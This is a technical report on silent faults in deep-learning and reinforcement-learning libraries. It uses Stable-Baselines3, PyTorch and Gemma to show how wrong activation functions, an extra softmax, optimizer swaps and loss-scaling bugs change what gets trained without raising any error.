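# Silent faults in deep-learning and reinforcement-learning libraries: wrong activations, wrong optimizers and overridden training code

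## What a silent fault is and where it can enter a training run

Deep learning fits large numerical functions, called neural networks, to data by gradually adjusting their internal numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and changes its weights to collect more reward. Few people write all of this from scratch. They take neural networks from libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow and learning algorithms from libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 (SB3), then add their own settings and code.

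A silent fault makes a program compute something other than intended without a crash, hang, error or warning. The run finishes, the program saves an agent, and the learning curve may even rise, but the agent is not the one its makers describe. Following one round of training through the code helps show where such a fault can enter.

### One training step in Stable-Baselines3

This report refers repeatedly to three algorithms. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a policy, the function that maps what an agent observes to its actions. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then updates the policy many times on that batch. A clipping rule in its loss removes the incentive to move the policy far from the version that collected the data.

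A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) also learns only from fresh experience, which it collects from several copies of the environment running in parallel. It makes one update per batch, without clipping, and then discards the batch. Stable-Baselines3's *A2C* page describes it as a synchronous, deterministic variant of an older method, A3C.

DQN (Deep Q-Network) learns to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores past experience in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so old data keep influencing the agent.

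PPO in SB3 alternates between gathering data and training on them. The gathering half sits in a class that PPO and A2C share, and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* shows the order of events:

1. The environment (a game, a simulator or some other task) returns an observation, and SB3 converts it to a tensor, the kind of number array that PyTorch works on.
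2. The policy network turns the observation into a probability distribution over actions, and SB3 samples one action. It records the logarithm of that action's probability, along with the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
3. SB3 hands the action to the environment's `step` function, which returns a reward and the next observation. All of this goes into a buffer.
4. After 2,048 such steps per environment copy, by default, SB3 computes an advantage A for every stored action: how much better things went than the network had estimated.

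Then training starts. As Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* shows, PPO goes through the buffer ten times in minibatches of 64. For each stored action a, taken after observation s, it compares the probability under the current weights with the recorded one:

r = exp( log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s) )

policy loss = −mean( min( A·r, A·clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) ) )

If an action has A = 2 and updates have raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.40, then r = 1.6, the unclipped term is 3.2 and the clipped term is 2.4. The loss uses the smaller term, 2.4, which no longer depends on r, so this action stops contributing to increases in its own probability. SB3 adds half the error of the reward estimates to the policy loss, plus an entropy term for exploration whose default weight is zero. PyTorch computes the gradients, SB3 shrinks them if their overall length exceeds 0.5, and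 the optimizer uses them to update the weights. With a single environment copy, SB3 makes ten passes over 32 minibatches, or 320 weight updates, before the agent acts again.

### Where user code plugs in

Silent faults most commonly enter a training run through an argument. PPO's constructor accepts more than twenty arguments, and one of them, `policy_kwargs`, can set the network's size, optimizer and activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that follows each layer). By default, the activation function is tanh and the optimizer is Adam with an epsilon (a small constant in the denominator of its update) of 0.00001, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*.

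Another way in is a subclass. A class is a bundle of data and functions (methods), and a subclass inherits everything in its base class except what it replaces. Replacing an inherited method is known as overriding it:

```python
class Trainer:
    def learning_rate(self): return 0.0003
class MyTrainer(Trainer):
    def learning_rate(self): return 0.003
print(MyTrainer().learning_rate())  # 0.003
```

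`Trainer` is the base class, `MyTrainer` the subclass, and the fourth line the override. If the user meant to type 0.0003, Python raises no error. SB3 relies on overriding throughout. Its shared class for PPO and A2C contains a `train` method that only raises an error, and each algorithm must override it. A missing `train` is therefore noticed at once, but a wrong one may go unnoticed. SB3's *Policy Networks* documentation page invites users to override network code too. Its example policy subclass overrides `_build_mlp_extractor` to install the user's own layers, and the constructor, `__init__`, to switch off orthogonal initialisation, SB3's default way of setting the starting weights.

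Wrappers alter what passes into or out of the environment, for instance by rescaling rewards or cropping images. Callbacks are user functions that Stable-Baselines3 (SB3) runs after every environment step, before it stores the step in the buffer. They receive the training loop's local variables, so a callback written only for logging changes what the agent learns from if it edits the reward array in place.

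SB3 checks for some of these faults. It rejects a minibatch of size 1 when advantage normalisation is on, because the calculation would produce invalid numbers, and it warns when the minibatch size does not divide the buffer evenly. A similar check can't catch a wrong choice between tanh and ReLU (an activation that sets negative inputs to zero), because both are valid activation functions.

### What "wrong" means

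Silent faults differ in who made the mistake, and the difference decides who can repair it.

A library bug can produce wrong results even when the user's code is correct. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes one in Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow. With three training examples and a batch size of two, Keras gave equal weight to the loss of the full batch (10) and the loss of the leftover batch (9), and reported an average of 9.5 instead of (2 × 10 + 9) / 3, or about 9.67. The weight updates were unaffected, but anyone comparing runs by their reported loss was using slightly wrong numbers.

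When a setting is wrong, the library runs as configured, but the configuration is not the one the user needed. For example, a user might leave SB3's default tanh in place while reproducing an experiment that used ReLU.

A faulty customisation is a mistake in code that the user wrote around or on top of the library. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, describes several: a running loss that the program never resets, inputs and labels that it shuffles separately, and a model whose new final layer the user froze along with the old ones, so that almost none of the model could be trained.

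These categories are not always easy to separate. One Keras user passed Adam a learning rate held in a variable, took one step, and then set the variable to zero, which should have frozen the weight. The weight kept falling, from 0.90 to 0.80, then 0.70, and eventually to 0.005. Tambon and colleagues count this as a library bug because neither a warning nor the documentation ruled out the practice, though they concede that one could blame the user for not using the scheduler that Keras provides for this purpose.

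The same line of code can be a legitimate design choice in one project and a fault in another. SB3's documentation gives `activation_fn=th.nn.ReLU` as an example of customisation, but that line is a fault in a project whose paper reports tanh. The same is true of choices made inside libraries. DQN agents that play Atari games receive a stack of recent frames as input, and at the start of a game some of those frames do not exist yet. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports that SB3 fills the gap with copies of a frame and Google's Dopamine library fills it with zeros. Either choice is wrong only if it differs from what was specified or reported. Nobody can find every silent fault by reading the code alone, because the code does not contain the intention. A faulty run can also score higher than the intended one would have, but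 the paper's description of the run is still false.

### How common silent faults are

Nobody knows how often silent faults occur, because researchers count bug reports and nobody reports a fault they haven't noticed. Every figure below therefore covers only faults that somebody caught.

Tambon and colleagues started from 1,168 closed issues labeled both "bug" and "keras" in TensorFlow's public tracker. Three reviewers independently judged whether each was a real bug, reproducible, silent and eventually fixed. All three agreed on 57, and after discussing the split votes and removing duplicates and user mistakes, they kept 77. That is 6.6% of the issues, but the filter was strict, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many silent bugs Keras had. The reviewers also rated impact on a four-step scale, from cosmetic on-screen effects to changed model results. The largest category, "wrong calculation",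 also had the most bugs at the top step, with 13.

They then surveyed 103 developers. The table sets the share of each category among the 77 bugs beside the survey answers.

| Category | Share of the 77 bugs | Developers who had met it | Developers rating its severity 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | 45% | 55% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | 48% | 69% |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | 34% | 21% |
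| Wrong save or reload | 13.0% | 47% | 75% |
| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | 51% | 45% |
| Performance degradation (speed or memory) | 5.2% | 55% | 58% |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | 28% | 53% |

Of the developers surveyed, 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than other bugs. They were self-selected from those reached by an invitation sent to 4,187 e-mail addresses and two Reddit forums. The mismatch between the second and third columns may be more useful. Slow running or high memory use was the fault that most developers had met, yet it accounts for only four of the 77 bugs, so issue trackers are evidently a poor guide to the problems users run into.

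*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) studied a wider sample of 1,000 fixed bugs from June 2018 to October 2021, with 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Crashes made up 51.4%. "Incorrect functionality", where the library misbehaves without crashing, came second at 24.3%. Of those 243 bugs, 115 produced wrong intermediate values, 105 wrong predictions and 23 a wrong model structure. The category does not match silent faults exactly, because 13 of the 243 were error messages with the wrong text, which a user can see. Mismatched tensor shapes more often caused crashes (80, against 39 cases of incorrect functionality), while numerical mistakes, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, more often caused incorrect functionality (21 cases, against 11 crashes).

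Both samples are now old, and the software has changed since. Much of the newer data concerns PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, which rewrites a model into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. The compiler accounted for 138 of them, and 57 of those were wrong outputs without any error, one fewer than the crashes. One of these silent bugs kept OLMo, a large language model, from converging in training. Silent bugs made up 41% of the compiler issues, well above Chen and colleagues' 24%, though a high-priority label selects for serious bugs and the two numbers do not measure the same thing.

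*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classified 308 fixed bugs in software that spreads training over many processors. It again found incorrect functionality among the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failed builds. In one such bug, a data loader kept serving the same prompts. *TTrace* (2025) reproduces 11 silent bugs from the issue trackers of two NVIDIA libraries for this kind of training and reports three new ones in their latest stable releases. Silent errors also occur in software that only runs trained models. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 such issues, and the most common symptom, at about 44%, was fluent text with lower benchmark scores.

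These studies all examine libraries. *torchtest2* is more informative about where in a user's whole program faults occur. Of the 28 PyTorch bug reports with reproducible code in its evaluation, 13 raised an exception, six turned out to be questions and nine were silent. Only three of the nine silent faults were in the model itself, as were only three of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection. The rest were in the training loop, the data handling, the distributed code or the framework. Both samples are small, but most of the entry points described above are also in the code around the network.

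In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a newer classification, which sorts silent bugs by how one could recognise them. They made it for a tool they built to search for such bugs automatically. Three of the nine categories are disagreements between two ways of running the same code: directly or compiled, directly or with just-in-time compilation, and on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor. The others are slow performance, wrong save or reload, wrong displayed message, wrong gradient, wrong output, and other functions that do not work as expected. They find that eight of the nine lack a general correctness check, a rule that would tell right from wrong for any function. To recognise a wrong output, for example, someone has to know what the right output would have been. Wrong gradients are the exception, because one can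 change an input slightly, measure how the output changes, and compare that with the gradient the library computed.

Few counts exist for reinforcement learning. An earlier classification drew on 761 posts and issues, but according to *muPRL* (2024) it concentrates on mistakes people make when writing an algorithm from scratch rather than when using a well-tested library. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) screened 7,075 issues and discussions from seven open-source frameworks for keywords that suggest a training failure. Only 48 reported one, and 23 of those gave no cause. The 48 reports came from people whose reward had visibly collapsed or whose loss had become an invalid number. A fault that only makes an agent worse would rarely lead anyone to open an issue.

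### Why reinforcement learning hides faults well

An image classifier trains on a fixed dataset, and there is often a published accuracy to compare it with. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so a fault that changes the network's outputs also changes the agent's first actions, then the observations that follow, and then everything in the buffer. The faulty agent and the intended agent soon train on different experience, so their losses are no longer comparable.

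PPO's loss is a poor indicator even within one run. If the network contains nothing random, such as dropout, the new and old policies are still identical on the first minibatch after data collection, so the probability ratio r is 1 for every action. SB3 shifts the advantages in that minibatch to a mean of zero before computing the loss, so the policy loss is −mean(A) = 0 whether the agent is good, bad or built with the wrong activation function.

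The code that reports the return, the sum of rewards an agent collects in one episode, can also be faulty. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a bug report on RLlib, another widely used library, about episode returns that counted only one agent's rewards when several agents shared a module.

Even a correctly reported return is noisy because it depends on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. SB3 sets the seed before building the network, so it determines the starting weights. After that, it affects which actions the agent samples and how SB3 shuffles the minibatches. One different action early on leads to different observations, and the feedback described above makes the runs diverge further. Changing only the seed therefore produces a different agent.

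The noise in an agent's return depends on the task. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, Stable-Baselines3 lists benchmark returns of 577 ± 65, 839 ± 56, 1230 ± 147 and 2019 ± 64, a spread of 3% to 12% of the mean. Suppose a fault lowers the third return by a tenth, or 123 points. If 147 is the standard deviation between runs, an experimenter needs about 16 × (147/123)², or 23 runs with the fault and 23 without, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. If 147 is the standard error of an average, single runs vary more than that and more of them are needed. With three or five seeds on each side, the experimenter would miss the fault more often than not. One task is weak evidence for a general figure, but on any task the required number of runs grows with the square of the noise.

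Even with a fixed seed, calculations on graphics processors can differ slightly from run to run. Tambon and colleagues give this as one reason why users cannot easily tell a library bug from ordinary variation or from a mistake of their own. Training can also adapt to a fault, because the optimizer adjusts the weights to whatever function the program actually computes. One developer in their survey wrote of wrong parameter settings: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

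## How a wrong activation function changes a network and its agent

Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. Without that step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Replacing one activation function with another changes nearly every number the network computes afterwards, but it can take just one word in a configuration and leaves the network's size and list of weights unchanged.

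### Four functions and their slopes

| Function | Formula | Range | Largest slope | Slope at x = −1 | Most that two layers can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 and above | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | −1 to 1 | 1, at x = 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0 to 1 | 0.25, at x = 0 | 0.20 | 1/16 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | about −0.17 and above | about 1.13, at x ≈ 1.41 | −0.08 | about 1.27 |

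Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. GELU is roughly ReLU with the corner rounded off and a shallow dip below zero for negative inputs. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that GELU often outperforms ReLU.

The slopes matter because of how training reaches the early layers. The gradient for an early weight measures how much a small change there would move the output, and every activation on the way multiplies that effect by its own slope. Take a single path through two hidden layers, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and call the sums that reach the two hidden neurons z₁ and z₂. Then

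d(output) / d(input) = w₃ · f′(z₂) · w₂ · f′(z₁) · w₁

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. With sigmoid, each f′ is at most 0.25, so the two layers together pass at most 1/16 of the signal, and ten layers would pass less than a millionth. This shrinkage is the vanishing-gradient problem.

ReLU passes the whole signal when both sums are positive and nothing when either is negative. If a ReLU neuron's sum is negative for every input, it receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. Such dead units are a known weakness of ReLU, and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) cites studies in which their share grows during training.

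Tanh can pass the full signal when both sums are near zero, but it flattens quickly. At x = 3, its slope, 1 − tanh²(x), is 0.0099, while sigmoid's is 0.045. Tanh is the flatter of the two beyond about ±1.66, so a network with large sums may lose more gradient with tanh than with sigmoid, even though tanh has the higher maximum slope in the table.

Smaller gradients do not always slow learning. Adam, SB3's default optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradients, which cancels much of a constant factor such as 1/16. Sigmoid therefore hurts a network with only two hidden layers less than one would expect from the table.

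### Why the fault is silent

PyTorch saves a network as a list of named arrays of numbers, and none of these four functions has any numbers to save. Take the network that SB3's DQN builds by default for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole using four observed values and two possible actions:

| Position in the network | Layer | Numbers saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear, 4 inputs to 64 outputs | 320 |
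| 1 | activation function | none |
| 2 | linear, 64 to 64 | 4,160 |
| 3 | activation function | none |
| 4 | linear, 64 to 2 | 130 |

The saved file, or checkpoint, holds 4,610 numbers whichever function is at positions 1 and 3. When a program loads the file, PyTorch compares the names and shapes of the arrays with those of the new network. It would therefore raise an error if the new network had 32 neurons per layer, but it raises none if the network has tanh where the original had ReLU.

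A ReLU network gives different outputs from the tanh network that produced its weights. Suppose a hidden neuron's input sum is −1. The neuron outputs −0.76 in the tanh network and 0 in the ReLU network. If it feeds the score of action A through a weight of −2, it adds 1.52 to the score under tanh and nothing under ReLU. Suppose nothing else contributes to A's score, and the only other action, B, has a score of 1. The tanh agent then picks A with probability 0.63, and the ReLU agent picks it with probability 0.27. The outputs also differ for positive sums. For a sum of 3, tanh gives 0.995 and ReLU gives 3.

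SB3's save and load functions avoid this problem because they store and restore `policy_kwargs` along with the weights. The risk arises when a user transfers only the weights, for instance to a network rebuilt by hand to run on a robot or in another library.

Activation functions with trainable parameters are an exception. PReLU learns the slope it applies to negative inputs, so a PReLU network's checkpoint contains extra arrays, and PyTorch by default raises an error when loading that checkpoint into a ReLU network. This check isn't designed to catch wrong activations, and it doesn't protect against mix-ups among the four functions in the table.

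### Defaults that differ between algorithms

SB3's default activation depends on the algorithm. The table gives the defaults for observations that are plain lists of numbers. It adds SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), two algorithms for continuous actions such as motor torques, and TD3's predecessor, DDPG.

| Algorithm | Hidden layers | Default activation | What happens to the network's output |
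|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, A2C | 64, 64 | tanh | SB3 samples an action and clips continuous ones to the allowed range |
| DQN | 64, 64 | ReLU | SB3 takes the action with the highest estimate |
| SAC | 256, 256 | ReLU | SB3 squashes the action with tanh |
| TD3, DDPG | 400, 300 | ReLU | SB3 squashes the action with tanh |

PPO and DQN are the pair most likely to cause trouble, because their layer sizes are identical. A user who passes `net_arch=[64, 64]` to both may report that they used the same network, but PPO ran with tanh and DQN with ReLU, as Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.policies* confirms for DQN. Any difference in return then mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the activation. The activation can also change unnoticed when a user copies a trained PPO policy into a DQN-style network, because every shape matches once the arrays are renamed.

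The `activation_fn` argument can also have no effect. For image observations, DQN's default network is a fixed set of convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) followed by one linear output layer. The convolutional part is hard-coded to use ReLU, and there are no other hidden layers for the argument to change. A user who sets `activation_fn=th.nn.Tanh` for an Atari game still gets ReLU, without a warning.

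Documentation examples can also cause accidental swaps. The Stable-Baselines3 example of a custom policy network for PPO uses ReLU in both the policy and value halves. Anyone who copies it to change the layer sizes also changes the activation from PPO's default.

### One softmax too many

An activation function can also go wrong at the output. For discrete actions, a policy network ends with one raw score per action. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

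pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

PyTorch's `Categorical` distribution, which SB3 uses for discrete actions, applies a softmax to the logits it receives. So does `CrossEntropyLoss`, PyTorch's usual loss for classification. A programmer who remembers that classifiers end in a softmax may also add one to the network. The built-in softmax then receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores.

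This puts a ceiling on how confident the policy can be. The most extreme output the added softmax can produce is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, and applying the formula again gives

largest possible probability = e / (e + n − 1)

The highest probability an action can have is 0.73 with two actions, 0.48 with four, and 0.14 with the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. No action's probability can fall to zero either. With four actions, each keeps a probability of at least 0.17, however bad it is.

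With four actions and logits of 5, 1, 0 and −1, the intended policy takes the first action with probability 0.973. An extra softmax changes the four probabilities to 0.466, 0.179, 0.177 and 0.177. If a task requires the first action ten times in a row, the intended policy succeeds 76% of the time, and the faulty one succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts.

The extra softmax preserves the order of the action scores, so an evaluation that always takes the top action gives the same result as it would without the extra softmax. SB3's evaluation helper takes the top action by default. The agent may therefore score well in evaluation but poorly in training episodes, which use sampled actions, and an engineer could easily attribute the gap to exploration. PPO's probability ratio does not reveal the problem either, because SB3 computes the old and new probabilities with the same faulty network.

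The extra softmax also harms learning. At the start of training, when all n actions are about equally likely, it divides the gradient on the logits by n. Later, the policy keeps sampling bad actions and filling the buffer with their results. With four actions, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, cannot fall below 1.27, compared with 1.39 for a uniformly random policy. A logged entropy that stays near its maximum while the deterministic score rises is a useful sign of this fault.

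In a classifier, the same mistake keeps the loss from approaching zero. With ten classes, the loss can't go below −ln(0.232) = 1.46, even if the network is certain and right about every example. An untrained network starts at ln(10) = 2.30, so the loss curve still falls and then flattens, much like an ordinary learning curve. Whatever the number of classes, the loss can never drop by more than 1 from its starting value.

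The effect of an extra softmax depends on where the user puts it. SB3 adds its own linear layer after a user's custom layers. A softmax at the end of those custom layers squeezes the hidden features, but this is a milder fault that does not create the ceiling, because the linear layer can widen the range of values again. The full effect needs a softmax after the last linear layer, which is easier to write in a hand-made policy.

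### Gemma and the two versions of GELU

A wrong activation can also be almost right. Because Φ(x) was once slow to compute, many programs use an approximation of GELU instead:

0.5 · x · (1 + tanh( √(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³) ))

At x = 1 the approximation gives 0.84119 and the exact function 0.84134. The largest gap is about 0.0005, at inputs near ±2.7.

In February 2024 Google published the weights of Gemma, a family of language models, and versions of the code to run them followed in several libraries. Daniel and Michael Han, brothers who develop the training tool Unsloth, compared these versions and listed eight problems in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024). One was that much of the code used the exact GELU, while Gemma needed the approximate one. According to Daniel Han's account, reproduced in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, nearly every implementation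 had this fault except those written in JAX, Google's numerical library. A likely reason is that JAX and PyTorch use the same name, `gelu`, for functions with different defaults. JAX computes the approximation by default, and PyTorch computes the exact function.

A copy of Hugging Face's Gemma code that the chip company d-Matrix uploaded has two settings for the activation. The code's documentation describes `hidden_act` as a legacy field that the newer `hidden_activation` overrides, but the class that builds the layers reads only `hidden_act`. Someone who finds `hidden_act` set to `gelu` and tries to correct the model by setting `hidden_activation` to the tanh version still gets exact GELU and no error.

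Han reported that all the fixes together cut the numerical error about a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 100 on his scale, mainly on long texts. He called the GELU bug a major issue, but no published figure isolates the effect of fixing it. Its share was probably small, because a GELU mismatch does not grow with the length of the text. Another of the eight bugs affected long texts in particular, because low-precision arithmetic rounded positions 8190 and 8191 to the same number, 8192. Han described a missing marker at the start of the training text as the most glaring problem, since it made the loss very high.

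The small gap could still add up, since the larger Gemma model applies GELU 24,576 times in each of 28 layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A member of the Gemma team replied in the same discussion that the inconsistencies mainly hurt further training, and that most of them did not affect people who only ran the finished models. That is plausible for GELU, because differences in the fourth decimal place would rarely change which token a model picks next.

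### Does a wrong activation make a worse agent?

A wrong activation function often does not make the agent worse. In the largest comparison, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, with over 50 configurable design choices. To study network design, they drew layer sizes, activation functions, starting weights and learning rates at random, trained each combination with three seeds, and compared the activations by their 95th-percentile results. Tanh did best and ReLU worst, and they recommended tanh for networks that are not too deep. So a PPO user who means to use ReLU but accidentally keeps SB3's tanh may well end up with a better agent.

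In the same experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared clipping continuous actions with squashing them through tanh. Squashing was slightly better overall and 30% better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, which they attributed mostly to smaller actions at the start of training. In SB3, PPO clips actions and SAC squashes them, so a comparison of the two algorithms also includes this difference.

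*Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports better results with tanh. On two versions of Ant, a four-legged robot whose legs several agents control together, networks with tanh learned faster and settled at a higher reward, while those with ReLU peaked earlier and then declined slightly. The method trains on the slope of the value estimate as well as the estimate itself, which gives a smooth activation an advantage it might not have in ordinary PPO.

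Lillo and Cheney's results are less clear. They trained one PPO agent on four simulated robots in turn, for a million steps each, and repeated the cycle three times, so the agent had to keep adapting to changing tasks. The table shows average final returns over five seeds, with standard deviations. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and excludes extreme runs.

| Task | ReLU | GELU | tanh | sigmoid |
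|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 731 ± 788 | 851 ± 458 | 1,896 ± 579 | 2,113 ± 812 |
| Ant | 1,042 ± 314 | 766 ± 145 | 235 ± 127 | 1,769 ± 244 |
| Hopper | −6,004 ± 12,000 | 32 ± 41 | 110 ± 48 | 336 ± 98 |
| Humanoid | about −1 million | about −15 million | 195 ± 36 | 342 ± 46 |
| Overall score | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Tanh scored more than twice as much as ReLU on HalfCheetah but less than a quarter as much on Ant, so the same swap would look like an improvement on one robot and a serious fault on the other. Sigmoid, which has the worst gradients in theory, beat the other three on every task, though an activation that Lillo and Cheney designed scored higher still, at 0.39. They credit sigmoid's result to its bounded output, which kept the simulated Humanoid from the numerical blow-ups that caused the huge negative returns. That cannot fully explain the result, since sigmoid also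 led on HalfCheetah and Ant.

The paper's description of its set-up names Walker2d as one of the four robots, but its result tables list Humanoid, so it is unclear which of the two was used. Each activation in the paper also had its own tuned learning rate, ten times lower for tanh than for ReLU. Andrychowicz and colleagues effectively tuned the rate too, by sampling it. After a silent swap, the network trains with whatever learning rate someone chose for the intended function, so both studies are likely to understate the harm of an accidental change.

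The ranking also depends on whether the data change during training. Lillo and Cheney trained an image classifier on all 100 categories of a dataset at once and reached 72.1% accuracy with ReLU, 66.5% with tanh and 58.8% with sigmoid. When the categories arrived in groups, one after another, accuracy fell to 24.4% with ReLU, 26.4% with tanh and 25.5% with sigmoid, so ReLU went from best to worst. Since an agent's data change as its behaviour changes, results from image classification are a poor guide to which activation is harmless in reinforcement learning.

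Sigmoid can also fail completely. In *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021), an agent had to learn which location went with each of several cues. With 8,192 hidden neurons, the tanh agent learned 9.7 associations on average. The sigmoid agent learned none, fewer than the 1.4 learned by a network with no nonlinearity. A variant of ReLU with a raised threshold learned 16 in every run.

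The effect of more exotic functions also depends on the task. Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, gave SAC agents a trainable activation, a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients change during training. These agents did about as well as agents with ReLU on 15 tasks from one benchmark suite but failed on 15 tasks from another, MetaWorld. In one task the denominator had become the constant 1, leaving a cubic polynomial that returned about −1,362 for an input of 1. The agent then greatly overestimated its future rewards. Adding a term that forces the function back towards zero for large inputs removed the explosions.

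An accidental swap can also cause harm through other code that assumes a particular activation. ReDo, a popular method for resetting neurons that have stopped working, flags a neuron when its average output is small compared with the rest of its layer. This makes sense for ReLU, because a neuron that always outputs zero also gets no gradient. But a tanh neuron whose input sums stay near zero has small outputs and the steepest slope, so ReDo can flag neurons that are among the easiest to train. In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with tanh and with sigmoid in SAC agents on Ant and left the other settings at their defaults, which is close to what an accidental swap does. ReDo worked well with ReLU, but with the other functions it sometimes made the agent perform worse than it did without resets. Their own method, which measures each neuron's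 gradient instead of its output, remained effective with all three.

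## How optimizer settings and optimizer bugs change what is learned

A wrong activation function changes a network's outputs from the first observation, but an optimizer fault changes only how training updates the network, so inspecting the untrained network won't reveal it. The fault may be the wrong optimizer, a wrong value for one of its settings, or a bug in the library's arithmetic.

### Four update rules

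Let θ be a single weight, g its gradient on the current minibatch, and γ the learning rate. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) subtracts γg from θ. The other three optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which they update before changing θ.

| Optimizer | Running averages | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | θ ← θ − γ·g |
| RMSprop | v ← α·v + (1 − α)·g² | θ ← θ − γ·g / (√v + ε) |
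| Adam | m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g, and v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g² | θ ← θ − γ·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) |
| AdamW | same as Adam | θ ← θ − γ·λ·θ, then Adam's update |

The average m smooths the direction of recent gradients, and √v estimates their usual size. Adam starts both averages at zero, which makes them too small early on, so at update t it uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). Epsilon (ε) prevents division by zero, and λ sets how strongly weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. According to PyTorch's *Adam* page, the defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 0.00000001.

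If a weight's gradient g stays constant across updates, RMSprop and Adam both settle at a step of γ times |g| / (|g| + ε), where γ is the learning rate. That ratio, the step factor, is close to 1 when |g| is much larger than ε. Adam therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, whether its gradient is 10 or 0.01.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

In SB3 a user can change the optimizer with one entry in `policy_kwargs`. Suppose someone trains PPO with SGD and leaves the learning rate at SB3's default of 0.0003. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01, the two optimizers take these steps:

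SGD: 0.0003 × 0.01 = 0.000003

Adam: 0.0003 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0003

Adam's step is a hundred times longer. With a gradient of 0.001 it would be about 990 times longer.

Gradients of this size are realistic for PPO, because SB3 shrinks the gradient whenever its norm exceeds 0.5. The default PPO agent for CartPole has 9,155 weights, so even a gradient at that limit has a typical size of only about 0.005 per weight, and SGD's steps would be roughly 190 times shorter than Adam's. The run finishes with ordinary-looking losses and an agent that has barely changed, and a user could easily blame a hard task or a badly designed reward.

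Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would correct the step size for only some weights. SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so a rate that suits a weight with a gradient of 0.01 is still a hundred times too low for a weight with a gradient of 0.0001.

The opposite swap, running an SGD recipe with Adam, is easier to notice. If the recipe sets a learning rate of 0.1, Adam moves most weights by about 0.1 per update, which usually ruins training within a few updates.

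### Why Adam hides a wrongly scaled loss

Suppose a bug multiplies every gradient by a positive constant c, from the first update on. Then m̂ becomes c·m̂. Because v̂ averages squares, it becomes c²·v̂, and its square root becomes c·√v̂. Adam's step is now

γ·c·m̂ / (c·√v̂ + ε) = γ·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/c)

so scaling the gradients by c has exactly the same effect as dividing epsilon by c. When epsilon is already small beside the gradients, almost nothing changes.

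Loss-scaling faults often arise in gradient accumulation, which sums gradients over several micro-batches before one weight update to imitate a larger batch. If a program sums the gradients of eight micro-batches without dividing by eight, SGD takes steps eight times too long. But for a weight whose correct gradient is 0.01, with epsilon at 0.00001, Adam's step grows by less than 0.1%, from 0.9990 to 0.9999 times the learning rate. Hugging Face's training library has had loss-scaling faults.

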